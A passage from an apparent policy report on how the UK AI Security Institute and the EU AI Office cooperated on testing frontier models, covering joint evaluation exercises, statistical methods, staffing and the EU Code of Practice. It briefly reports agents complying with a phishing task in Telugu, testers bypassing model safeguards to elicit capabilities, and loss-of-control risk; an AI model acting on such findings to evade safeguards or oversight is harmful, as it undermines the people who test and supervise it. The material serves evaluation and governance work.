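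Both accounts are partly right. The criminal misuse team was new, and so was the emphasis on working with defence scientists. But Kyle also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report on the possibility that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and he called the institute critical to dealing with those dangers. Loss of control therefore stayed within its remit, despite the name. He also promised that the institute would test models from any country and share its research with allies.

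The change probably made little practical difference to the EU AI Office. The Office's concern with fundamental rights extends to some kinds of discrimination, which a British minister had now publicly said were not UK AISI's job. But the two bodies had as much reason as before to share information about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

### The Commission's turn to competitiveness

In Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also wanted to talk about something other than safety. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she credited earlier summits with laying the groundwork for AI safety and said this one was "focused on action". The action was mostly funding through InvestAI, a plan she announced to raise €200 billion for AI, of which investors and companies had pledged €150 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches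 InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) mentions a €20 billion fund within the plan for "gigafactories", large computing centres for developing the most complex models.

The German broadcaster DW noted that the words "rules" and "regulations" came up only once in von der Leyen's speech. She used them to defend the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. "Safety is in the interest of business", she said, and then promised to "cut red tape". Fortune (2025) reported that she spoke immediately after JD Vance, the American vice-president, who had warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry.

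In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the digital omnibus on AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) dates the resulting law to 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties have little to do with UK AISI's work, and the EU kept to its timetable for the part of the Act most relevant to that work, the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

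British and European leaders came to say similar things about growth. In *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a note for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) finds that both want to be more competitive and to depend less on others for critical technologies. Britain has "AI Growth Zones" for data centres, the EU has its gigafactories, and Britain also takes part in the EU's smaller "AI factories" programme. The two were less alike on security. Britain made it the declared purpose of its AI institute, whereas joint EU-UK work on security has mainly been in defence and cyber policy. The AI Office continued to combine enforcement with promotion.

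### The Oxford brief

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the brief by Thurnherr and colleagues on 12 March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. Thurnherr and colleagues thought the timing was good because the institute and the office were hardly a year old and could still build links into the way they worked. The brief defines four levels of engagement and covers 15 activities, from designing tests to recruiting researchers. For each activity, it suggests what the two bodies could do at some or all of those levels.

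Collaboration, the closest level, suits problems that involve little sensitive information and that neither body can solve alone, or that are urgent. Once the Office had a technical unit, the two could, for example, design and run joint tests of models already on the market. British and European testers would have the hacking model from the first section attack the same mock network after its release. Testing after release would suit the Office, whose power to test arguably begins then, but it would not make use of UK AISI's earlier access to models.

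Coordination makes sense when results have to fit together and one body has a skill that the other needs, provided that sharing carries little security risk. The main example is a policy on who evaluates which models. UK AISI might lead on developing new tests, while the Office works out how to standardise tests and use them in regulation. Thurnherr and colleagues thought that UK AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be particularly useful to the Office, and to companies that must show they comply with the Act. They also warned that this division of labour works badly if the results are relevant only in the jurisdiction that produced them.

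Communication is suitable when both sides benefit from the same information and little of it is sensitive. Incident reporting is the obvious example. If criminals used the hacking model against a hospital in Lyon, the Office could tell UK AISI, which might already know of a similar attack in Leeds. Since the two may define an incident differently, the brief suggests sending the reports with a guide to interpreting them.

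Thurnherr and colleagues give three reasons for separation. The first is confidentiality, because each additional person who holds the results of a sensitive test before release could leak them. The second is that joint work takes up staff time and may bring the other side little benefit. The third is that priorities can differ. Britain might tolerate a different level of some local risk, or want a different relationship with the United States, and they cite its refusal to sign in Paris as an example. They call these "political decisions" and see no need for the two bodies to agree on them. They also suggest that separation can be good for the science when a method is uncertain and two teams interpret the same results independently.

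Their most concrete proposal is a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that is not legally binding. They offer it as a starting point for making test results comparable. They also suggest that the two bodies jointly fund researchers to work in each office in turn. These placements could do more for technical convergence than the memorandum. A tester who had worked in London and Brussels would know how each team counts a model's refusals and decides that a test has gone wrong, details that people rarely write down in full.

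The brief contains no draft agreement, budget or timetable, and leaves the details to officials and civil society. A more basic difficulty is that its first three levels all require the information to be of low sensitivity. This rule is sensible, but it excludes many of the pre-release tests that UK AISI is best placed to run. The renaming probably made this worse, because the more closely UK AISI works with the national security community, the more of its findings it will have to keep from Brussels.

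### What the two sides took up

The first EU-UK summit, held in London two months later on 19 May 2025, was an opportunity for an agreement. Niestadt notes that the joint statement did not explicitly mention digital policy. A separate security and defence partnership covered cyber issues, critical infrastructure and foreign disinformation.

Both sides had many other issues to negotiate. The Labour Party had promised a "reset" with the EU in its 2024 election manifesto and made four specific pledges, on food checks, touring artists, professional qualifications and a security pact. *EU-UK relations* (Bond, 2026) counts 20 areas of cooperation in another of the summit's documents and reports that momentum faded afterwards. Talks on British access to an EU defence fund broke down, largely over the price.

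Relations were warmer by the second summit, held in Brussels on 20 November 2026. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), the leaders call the EU and the UK "neighbours, friends, and like-minded, strategically important partners". The statement has 72 points, and Santi (2026), in *Vertice Ue-Regno Unito, c'è il primo accordo post-Brexit*, names agreements on food, carbon emissions and young people as the main results. The explanatory papers in the Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) cover the same three subjects.

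As of December 2026, UK AISI and the EU AI Office do not appear to have published a memorandum of understanding or any other agreement between them, or to have announced a scheme for rotating researchers. They may have an understanding that they have not made public. In March 2026, Niestadt described EU-British cooperation on digital matters as mostly dialogue, exchange of information and joint work in international forums, and mentioned the two bodies only in connection with international work on AI safety.

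Britain has been more willing to sign such documents with others. By March 2025 UK AISI had memoranda with the American and Singaporean institutes. In autumn 2026 the government added the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which includes exploring staff exchanges, and the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

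The Commission already had an agreement with another British body, the communications regulator Ofcom. DG Connect, the AI Office's parent department, signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom in May 2024 to support enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which both oblige online platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful content. According to Niestadt, the two bodies planned joint training, expert dialogues and studies on subjects such as protecting children. Thurnherr and colleagues wanted something similar for AI. DG Connect and Ofcom signed the arrangement before Labour came to power and began its reset, so officials did not have to wait for a summit.

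UK AISI has more to lose from an agreement of this kind than Ofcom did. Ofcom and the Commission enforce similar laws, so what one learns about a platform may help the other. UK AISI depends on AI companies' goodwill, which it could strain by passing findings about an unreleased model to a regulator. An agreement could exclude such findings, but then it would cover mainly methods and published results, which UK AISI and the AI Office can already discuss.

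The Office's contacts with the American institute are a closer comparison, because that institute, like UK AISI, was not a regulator. Thurnherr and colleagues describe these contacts as "technical dialogues", in addition to the Network's first meeting. The Office could evidently hold technical talks with a foreign testing body under a looser arrangement than the memorandum between UK AISI and the American institute. It may have similar talks with UK AISI.

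The quarrel in Paris therefore does little to explain the lack of an early agreement. Other cooperation continued after it, and British and EU officials held their third formal dialogue on cyber policy in December 2025. A likelier reason is that in early 2025 the Office had not yet evaluated a model and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The companies' confidential information would have remained an obstacle later. Both bodies also belonged to the Network, where their staff could test models together without a separate agreement.

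## The joint tests, November 2024 to July 2025

The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The EU AI Office is not named as a tester in the first. In the second, the European Commission contributed to the analysis, and in the third the Office ran tests alongside UK AISI. The two bodies tested models that anyone could download and were more interested in how to test than in how well these models performed.

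### San Francisco and Paris

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One tested school maths, one tested reading comprehension, and one compared the model's performance in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* mentions input from other members but does not name the Office.

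The institutes got different scores on the maths problems, although all three showed the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. Their staff exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to extract the final answer from its text. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

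On the reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. UK AISI used only basic ones and scored the model at 73.3 out of 100. The American testers told it to reason step by step, spent more time adapting their instructions to the benchmark, and got 82.7. Both scores are correct, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do. Measuring that maximum matters more when testers are looking for dangerous abilities.

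Britain, Japan and Singapore led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore tested the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages with about 700 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They also concluded that people still had to check the automatic grader, especially where the harm was subtle.

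UK AISI led a cybersecurity strand and ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, Cybench and an internal one that France had developed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists the European Commission among the members that gave input and helped with the analysis. This time the members agreed on the model's instructions before testing, and all used UK AISI's Inspect software to run the tests and read the logs. They found that this saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

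### Who did what in the third exercise

The Network published the first results of its third exercise in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. All ten members except the United States took part. The exercise covered agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because they use tools and take many steps, any of which can fail.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In one task, the testers told two agents to pose as customer service for the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and send a customer a link to a fake PIN-change page. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. The better agent behaved safely in about 57 percent of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35 percent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* credits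 six other members with work on this strand, but not the Office or UK AISI.

UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand and ran its tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the Office as one of three members that ran them. Staff from the Office, Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Korea then analysed the transcripts, dividing up questions such as how often an agent gave up, invented facts or ran into a fault in the test environment.

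The three testing bodies first ran the same baseline tests to make sure that their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues give results only for the group as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether the UK and the EU got the same score before the work was pooled. In the first exercise, readers could compare the UK and US scores.

### The tasks and the shared software

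Both benchmarks consist of "capture the flag" tasks, a common format in hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a file or behind a flaw in a program. Contestants prove they solved the task by submitting the flag. In one task, the agent received an encrypted message and a public key, and had to break the same type of encryption three times.

Cybench is a harder benchmark than Intercode. *Cybench* (Zhang, Ho and Liang, 2024) selected 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Without hints, the best agents of the time solved only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. The joint test used 79 Intercode tasks, which come from picoCTF, a competition aimed at students.

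The testers ran both tests with Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. Inspect divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model and may give it tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. It also logs each attempt. Because models use different formats for messages and tool calls, UK AISI suggested code to translate them into Inspect's format. An analyst in Nairobi or Brussels could then read a transcript from London without working out how the testers there had recorded it.

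Some of the shared software came from outside Britain. The members used a version of Cybench that the American institute had written, although the United States was not taking part. Singapore ran its strand on its own testing software, Moonshot.

Inspect had been open to anyone since May 2024, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The Office's use of it is therefore good evidence that its staff could work with British methods, but weaker evidence of a close relationship.

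### The settings

By default, each agent had ten attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Agents could enter computer commands through a tool called bash and run Python programs. Seah and colleagues call the two models E and F and do not identify their developers.

The testers then changed one setting at a time:

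- They raised the token limit to 5 million.
- They tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with 0.7 as the default. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token, so a higher value makes its behaviour more varied.
- They added instructions to reason in steps, in one version with a worked example.
- They removed either the bash tools or the Python tool.

They also used the ten attempts to work out how much certainty each further attempt added.

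### How HiBayES separates the effects

Comparing average scores before and after a change can mislead, partly because the data had gaps. For example, Model F had no Cybench results at the higher token limit. Even if the extra tokens had made no difference, the average over all runs would have risen from about 44 to 52 percent, because the runs at the higher limit leave out the weaker model's attempts at the harder benchmark. These averages assume the success rates the two models had without extra instructions.

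UK AISI's statistical framework, HiBayES, takes account of this. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, start from the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds and express it as the logarithm of the odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They treat this number as a sum of separate effects. For the joint test the sum looks roughly like this:

log-odds of success = overall average + benchmark + task + model + temperature + model-and-temperature + token limit + tools + instructions

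The software estimates all the terms together from all the runs. Each run counts towards the terms for its own model and benchmark, so the missing Cybench runs no longer look like a benefit of extra tokens. The combined term for model and temperature allows for a high temperature reducing one model's performance but not the other's.

Log-odds also account for scores having less room to move near 0 or 100 percent. If removing a tool lowered the log-odds by 0.5, an agent's success rate would fall from 50 to about 38 percent on one task, but only from 90 to about 85 percent on an easier one.

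The framework is "hierarchical" because it groups attempts into tasks and tasks into benchmarks. When there are few attempts at a task, HiBayES pulls the estimate for that task towards the average of its group. If an agent solved one Cybench task in two of ten attempts and failed every attempt at nearly all the others, its estimate for that task would be somewhat below 20 percent, since the two successes may have been partly luck. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common because a single task on some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

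The analysis is "Bayesian" because the analysts state in advance which effects they consider plausible, then revise that assumption using the data. In the joint test, their starting assumption was centred on no effect and allowed for moderate variation in either direction. The result for each setting is a range, the 95 percent credible interval, which contains the true effect with 95 percent probability if the model and its assumptions are right. If the range includes zero, the setting may still have an effect, but the data are too weak to establish one.

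Seah and colleagues compared several equations and kept the one that fitted best. It allows for more variation than coin tosses with a fixed chance of success would produce. UK AISI's *HiBayES* describes an earlier case in which this type of equation worked well for tasks that models either always or never solved.

### What changed the score

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With no added instructions, Model E succeeded in 10.5 percent of attempts on Cybench and 67.5 percent on Intercode, while Model F succeeded in 8.2 percent on Cybench and 56.5 percent on Intercode. These figures come from the comparison of instructions, which the testers ran at a temperature of 1.0 instead of the default 0.7. Model E tended to do better overall, but the credible intervals for the two models overlapped slightly.

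HiBayES found no significant effect from changing the instructions. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5 to 62 percent when the testers told it to reason in steps, but that drop alone does not show that the instruction did harm.

Removing a tool had no significant effect either, though this was a mild intervention because Bash and Python remained installed on the computer. The agents soon found that they could run one from inside the other. This workaround took more tokens. Without its Python tool, Model F used about 120 times as many on Intercode.

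Doubling the token limit brought almost no additional successes. This is surprising at first, because Model E had reached the limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on Cybench. The transcripts suggest that it had been stuck long before then. The two models failed in different ways, as these figures from Seah and colleagues show:

| Behaviour | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the 2.5 million token limit (failed Cybench attempts) | about 81% | 19% |
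| Gave up (failed attempts, default instructions) | under 10% | about 40% |
| Repeated the same tool call at least three times running | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Restated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Tried to use a tool that did not exist | 2% | 33% |

More tokens let Model E continue for longer without making progress, while Model F had usually stopped before using them. Both had achieved nearly all their successes before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, which could make good use of a larger budget. They recommend that testers use a comparable model to find the point of diminishing returns and set the limit beyond it.

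The uncertainty in the success rates shrank over the first five attempts at each task but changed little between five and ten. One likely reason is that repetition reduces only the uncertainty that comes from luck within a task. The rest depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, and testers would need more tasks to reduce it.

The published accounts contradict each other about the effect of temperature. UK AISI's summary states that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose while Model E was largely unaffected, and the full report's list of key findings repeats this. The detailed analysis in the full report shows the reverse, both in the HiBayES results and in the raw scores. Model E's average score on Intercode was about 39 percent lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest, although the model tried more than twice as many different commands. The detailed analysis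 is more reliable, and the list of key findings probably has the models' letters swapped.

Even so, the cause may be the sampling rules rather than the models themselves. The three institutes had taken care to align their set-ups, but these rules still differed. The testers limited Model F to the 64 most likely next tokens and excluded the least likely of those. Model E had no such limits, so a high temperature could make it produce much less likely tokens.

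### Three successes in ten

If an agent finds the flag in three of its ten attempts at a task, its average score is 0.3. Its score on the measure testers call pass@10 is 1, because at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. Its pass@5 is the chance that five attempts picked at random from the ten include at least one success. This is true of 231 of the 252 possible picks, so the agent's pass@5 is about 0.92.

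If a criminal can try again unnoticed, one success is enough, so 1 describes the risk better than 0.3. The lower figure is closer if the first failure would set off an alarm and lock the criminal out.

In the joint test, models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on many tasks. On Intercode, this happened on 45 of the 79 tasks for Model F and 39 for Model E. The members reported averages and suggested that future exercises consider measures such as pass@10. A British and a European tester with identical transcripts could publish very different scores if one used averages and the other pass@10, or if they treated refusals differently.

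### Broken tests

Some agents failed partly because the test was faulty. Analysts searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable", and found signs of a fault in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. They did not run this search on Cybench.

On one task, both agents failed all ten attempts. The analysts found that an agent had tried to download a file but could not reach the website, though the analysts could open the same file in an ordinary browser. In the triple-encryption task, the instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

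A fault in the transcript did not necessarily cause the failure. Seah and colleagues believe a more capable agent would probably have solved the affected tasks another way. But the faults could substantially affect the comparison between the models. If testers discarded every failed attempt with a suspected fault, Model F's success rate on Intercode would rise from 56.5 to about 68 percent and Model E's from 67.5 to about 70, which would close most of the gap. This rough calculation biases both success rates upward because it keeps any successes that occurred despite a fault, and the two sets of figures may come from runs at different temperatures.

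Seah and colleagues advise testers to check that every task is solvable and to consider excluding any that repeatedly fail because of a fault. If the Office based a fine on such a test, it would have to justify dropping any tasks after seeing the results.

### Limits

The cybersecurity strand covered two openly released models, and larger or closed ones may behave differently. Even with ten attempts per task, the confidence intervals remained wide, especially when analysts split the results by temperature, tools or instructions. A larger test might therefore find significant effects where this one found none. Some of the transcript analysis also relied on AI models to spot behaviours such as repetition, and these models miss some cases and raise false alarms.

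Both benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. They have also become too easy. According to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model solved every Cybench task it was given, each at the first attempt, and Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated. In a June 2026 newsletter, Doroshenko lists a score of 100 percent on Intercode for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The advice on finding faults and setting limits is still useful, but the 2025 scores are of very little use for judging current models.

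The strand also did not require special access to a model, such as an unreleased version or one with its safeguards switched off, so the members did not practise negotiating terms with a developer or protecting its secrets.

### Trust between the testers

In March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues counted no evaluations by the Office. By July, the Office's staff had run tests of hacking agents in a project that UK AISI led. British staff evidently trusted them to run the tests competently, because a mistake in one institute's runs would have affected the results that all of them published. The Office in turn accepted British software and a British statistical method, both of which it could inspect.

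The joint tests required only limited trust, since the models and benchmarks were public and neither side had to reveal much. The members also kept the models anonymous in the published results, so no company had reason to complain. France showed more trust in the Paris exercise by letting UK AISI run France's internal benchmark, which would lose much of its value if the tasks leaked.

The Office was meanwhile planning to acquire its own tests. In a 2025 tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission sought contractors to develop evaluation tools "private to the Commission" for cyberattacks and four other types of risk, and a separate system for testing agents. The contractors would also bring in existing public tests. Keeping some tests private makes sense because a company that knows the tasks can train its model to pass them. But UK AISI can check a private test only if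 the Office decides to share it.

Enforcement would require more trust than the joint test did. If UK AISI told the Office that a particular model could break into company networks, the Office would have to decide whether to act on a result it had not produced and that the developer might dispute.

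## People who moved and the EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026

By autumn 2025, at least one member of the EU AI Office's safety unit had worked at UK AISI and knew from experience how it tested models. Three of the nine outside experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice had also worked for UK AISI or another part of the British government. The chapter resembles UK AISI's published methods in many respects. The drafters' work in Britain may be one reason, but AI companies' practices and a shared research literature could have led to much the same text.

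### Moves between London and Brussels

Friederike Grosse-Holz appears to be the only person publicly named as having moved between the two bodies. Her speaker biography for CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, lists her as Lead of AI Safety at the AI Office and mentions her background in biology and her work at UK AISI on AI and the life sciences.

At UK AISI she co-wrote a post about testing models with open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers. Testers learn more about what a model can do from these than from multiple-choice questions, which software can easily mark. But the institute explained in the post that open-ended questions are hard to write and to grade automatically. Someone who has done this work for months brings a new employer practical knowledge that no joint statement contains. The Oxford brief proposed rotating researchers to transfer the same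 kind of knowledge.

At least two people moved the other way in 2025, from the Office to UK AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article relies on public LinkedIn posts and does not name the people or describe their jobs. That makes three documented moves between two bodies that together employed about 375 people at the time. Others may have moved without announcing it.

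The Office also recruited from places other than UK AISI. The safety unit's first staff member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller came from Google.

### What limits movement

It is easier to move from Brussels to London than the other way. Transformer reports that Commission staff must be EU citizens, so a British tester without a second passport cannot apply. The Commission is also under pressure to balance its staff across 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted there was a written quota and thought officials more likely had an "implicit political desire" for a mix. UK AISI, by contrast, advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. The exceptions presumably include posts that require security clearance, and UK AISI's closer work with defence scientists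 may have increased the number of such posts.

London also has an advantage in pay. The Office advertised salaries equivalent to $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. That is decent by academic standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission has rigid pay scales, whereas UK AISI can pay more than the civil service normally does. UK AISI also had more initial funding, at £100 million compared with the Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, quoted in Transformer.

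Hiring at the Office took several months. Risto Uuk, one of Thurnherr's co-authors, told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited.

Secondments would avoid some of these obstacles, because a seconded employee usually stays on the home employer's payroll. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced a partnership with Canada's institute that would "enable secondment routes" between the two. UK AISI and the Office do not appear to have a similar arrangement.

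### The two vacant posts

For most of this period, the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) passed on a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, would head the safety unit. He did not get the job, and the Commission didn't fill it until December 2025, when it appointed Matthieu Delescluse. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, he had two decades of experience in digital policy.

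The adviser's post took even longer to fill. The Commission first looked for a candidate among its own officials, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already. They pointed out that in less than three months UK AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years' experience at leading AI companies. The Commission later advertised the post, and applications closed in December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that the adviser would focus on testing and evaluating models with the safety unit, and that the job was still vacant in May.

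Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, is now the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates his appointment to about when the Office began enforcing the Act, in August 2026. His field is verification, which uses mathematics to check whether a system will stay within set limits, whereas UK AISI's tests are mostly experimental. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have replaced either him or Delescluse.

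The Office therefore supervised the drafting of the Code and took part in the 2025 joint tests without a permanent head of safety or a lead scientist. This probably made the outside drafters more important, because the Office had nobody of comparable standing in charge of the science.

### Who drafted the safety chapter

On 30 September 2024, after an open call, the European Commission (2024) announced the 13 independent experts who would lead the four working groups drafting the Code. Nine of them, in three groups, were responsible for the chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists all nine on its title page. Five had worked for UK AISI or the British government, or had led the International AI Safety Report, according to the biographies the Commission published for the opening meeting.

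| Drafter | Role in the drafting | Earlier or parallel work |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Helped build UK AISI's technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical measures | Advised the British technology secretary and co-founded UK AISI |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, company governance | Worked in the UK Cabinet Office on secondment |
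| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical measures | Chairs the Report |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical measures | Lead writer of the Report's interim edition |

Bengio also sat on UK AISI's advisory board, according to Petropoulos and Reddel. All three leaders of the group on technical measures therefore had ties to UK AISI or the Report. The other four drafters were Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Marietje Schaake and Anka Reuel. Their biographies mention no work for the British government, though Ziosi was at the Oxford research group that later published the brief by Thurnherr and colleagues.

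Zacherl's case is the most relevant to testing methods. He had helped set up a British team that evaluated what models could do on their own, and then helped lead the European group that wrote the rules on evaluations. But he was one of three leaders of that group and, according to his biography, was independent by then.

The drafters had to take other people's views into account. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and AI companies had separate workshops with the chairs. Three members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The drafters missed their deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July.

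On that day the nine drafters issued a statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces alongside the chapter. They urged the Commission to expand the safety unit to 100 people and cited UK AISI as proof that a government could recruit leading specialists. They praised its team of headhunters, its trips to California to meet candidates, its higher pay and the speed of its hiring, but did not praise the way it tests models. A year later the safety unit was still well short of 100 people.

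### Which risks to test for

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is a good text to compare with the Code. It dates from October 2024, when the Code's drafters were just starting work. UK AISI was then testing whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or misuse chemistry and biology. It was also studying how far models could manipulate people's beliefs and whether agents could act "in ways that might limit human oversight".

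The Code has much the same list. Companies that sign it must always assess four "specified systemic risks": cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". UK AISI was already working on all of these risks except the radiological and nuclear ones.

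The two differ more on other risks. Under the Code, companies must also look for dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with discrimination, privacy and the environment among the examples. They must therefore consider damage to fundamental rights, but it is not one of the four risks they must treat as present from the start. British ministers had left bias to other parts of government. UK AISI was also interested in crime, and UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists "criminal misuse" among the institute's research areas in 2025. In the Code, child sexual abuse material is just one example of the further risks to consider.

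Both texts also require testers to work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. UK AISI wanted to design evaluations around "specific pathways to harm", and the Code requires companies to model the "pathways through which a systemic risk" might arise. This similarity is more telling than the list of risks, because as of early 2026 the Network's members had still not agreed on the use of such risk models.

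### Capability elicitation

UK AISI and the Code's drafters both worried that testers would wrongly conclude a model is harmless because they had not tried hard enough. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* aims to "avoid underestimating what models can do" and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. The Code requires companies to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation".

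UK AISI and the EU Code of Practice recommend similar techniques. In 2024, UK AISI listed rewriting prompts, adjusting settings such as temperature, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and "scaffolding", which means building software around the model that gives it tools or lets it try repeatedly. The Code mentions prompts, further training, scaffolding and tools, and adds "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while working on a task.

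Both also relate the testers' effort to what an attacker could do. UK AISI planned more specialised work if the concern was "motivated and well-resourced malicious actors". The Code requires testers to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. For example, an afternoon of simple prompts would not meet this standard if the hacking model from the first section could help a state's intelligence service.

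UK AISI and the Code take similar approaches to refusals in testing, but neither settles how to count them. UK AISI accepted that testers might have to break a model's safeguards to see its underlying abilities. Under the Code, testing teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineers to find and fix refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. Following this advice will leave fewer refusals to score, but the Code has no rule for scoring those that remain, so a company could still count them as failures if it could defend the choice.

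The texts differ most in how confident they sound. UK AISI said that how far evaluations could reveal a model's full abilities was an "open scientific question" and admitted that its own methods had "a long way to go". The Code nonetheless commits companies to using techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art". Companies and the Office may well disagree about what that means in a particular case.

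### The written argument for safety

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already prepare them. *Safety cases at AISI*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a British defence standard, which asks for a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The institute later divided a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that connects them.

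The Code requires something close to a safety case, though it does not use the term. Before releasing a model, a company must prepare a Model Report for the Office. The report must contain a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead.

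Suppose the company with the hacking model wants to sell it only to vetted security firms. It might claim that the model will not noticeably increase the number of successful attacks. It could offer as evidence its test results, its checks on customers and a failed attempt by hired hackers to get round the safeguards. It would have to explain why a customer could not pass the model's work on to criminals. It might also say that its reasoning would fail if someone stole the model or if a new tool doubled the model's success rate. If either happened, the Code would require an updated report. Even without such an event, a company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their abilities and behaviour have stayed the same.

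The Code goes further than UK AISI had by requiring a justification for every model with systemic risk that a signatory releases, whether or not the science is ready. In 2024, UK AISI thought evidence from capability evaluations was enough for existing models, which were too weak to cause irreversible loss of control. It was sketching safety cases for future models and did not think anyone could yet write a complete one.

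The Code is weaker than a strict safety case in another respect, because the company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, though it has to explain its choices. Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. A well-written argument could therefore rest on a generous definition of acceptable risk. The Office would have to challenge the definition, and more test results alone would not help it do so.

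### Outside evaluators

UK AISI said that outsiders who test a model can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest, find weaknesses the company has missed, and keep governments informed. But it thought the science was "too nascent" for such tests to certify that a model was safe.

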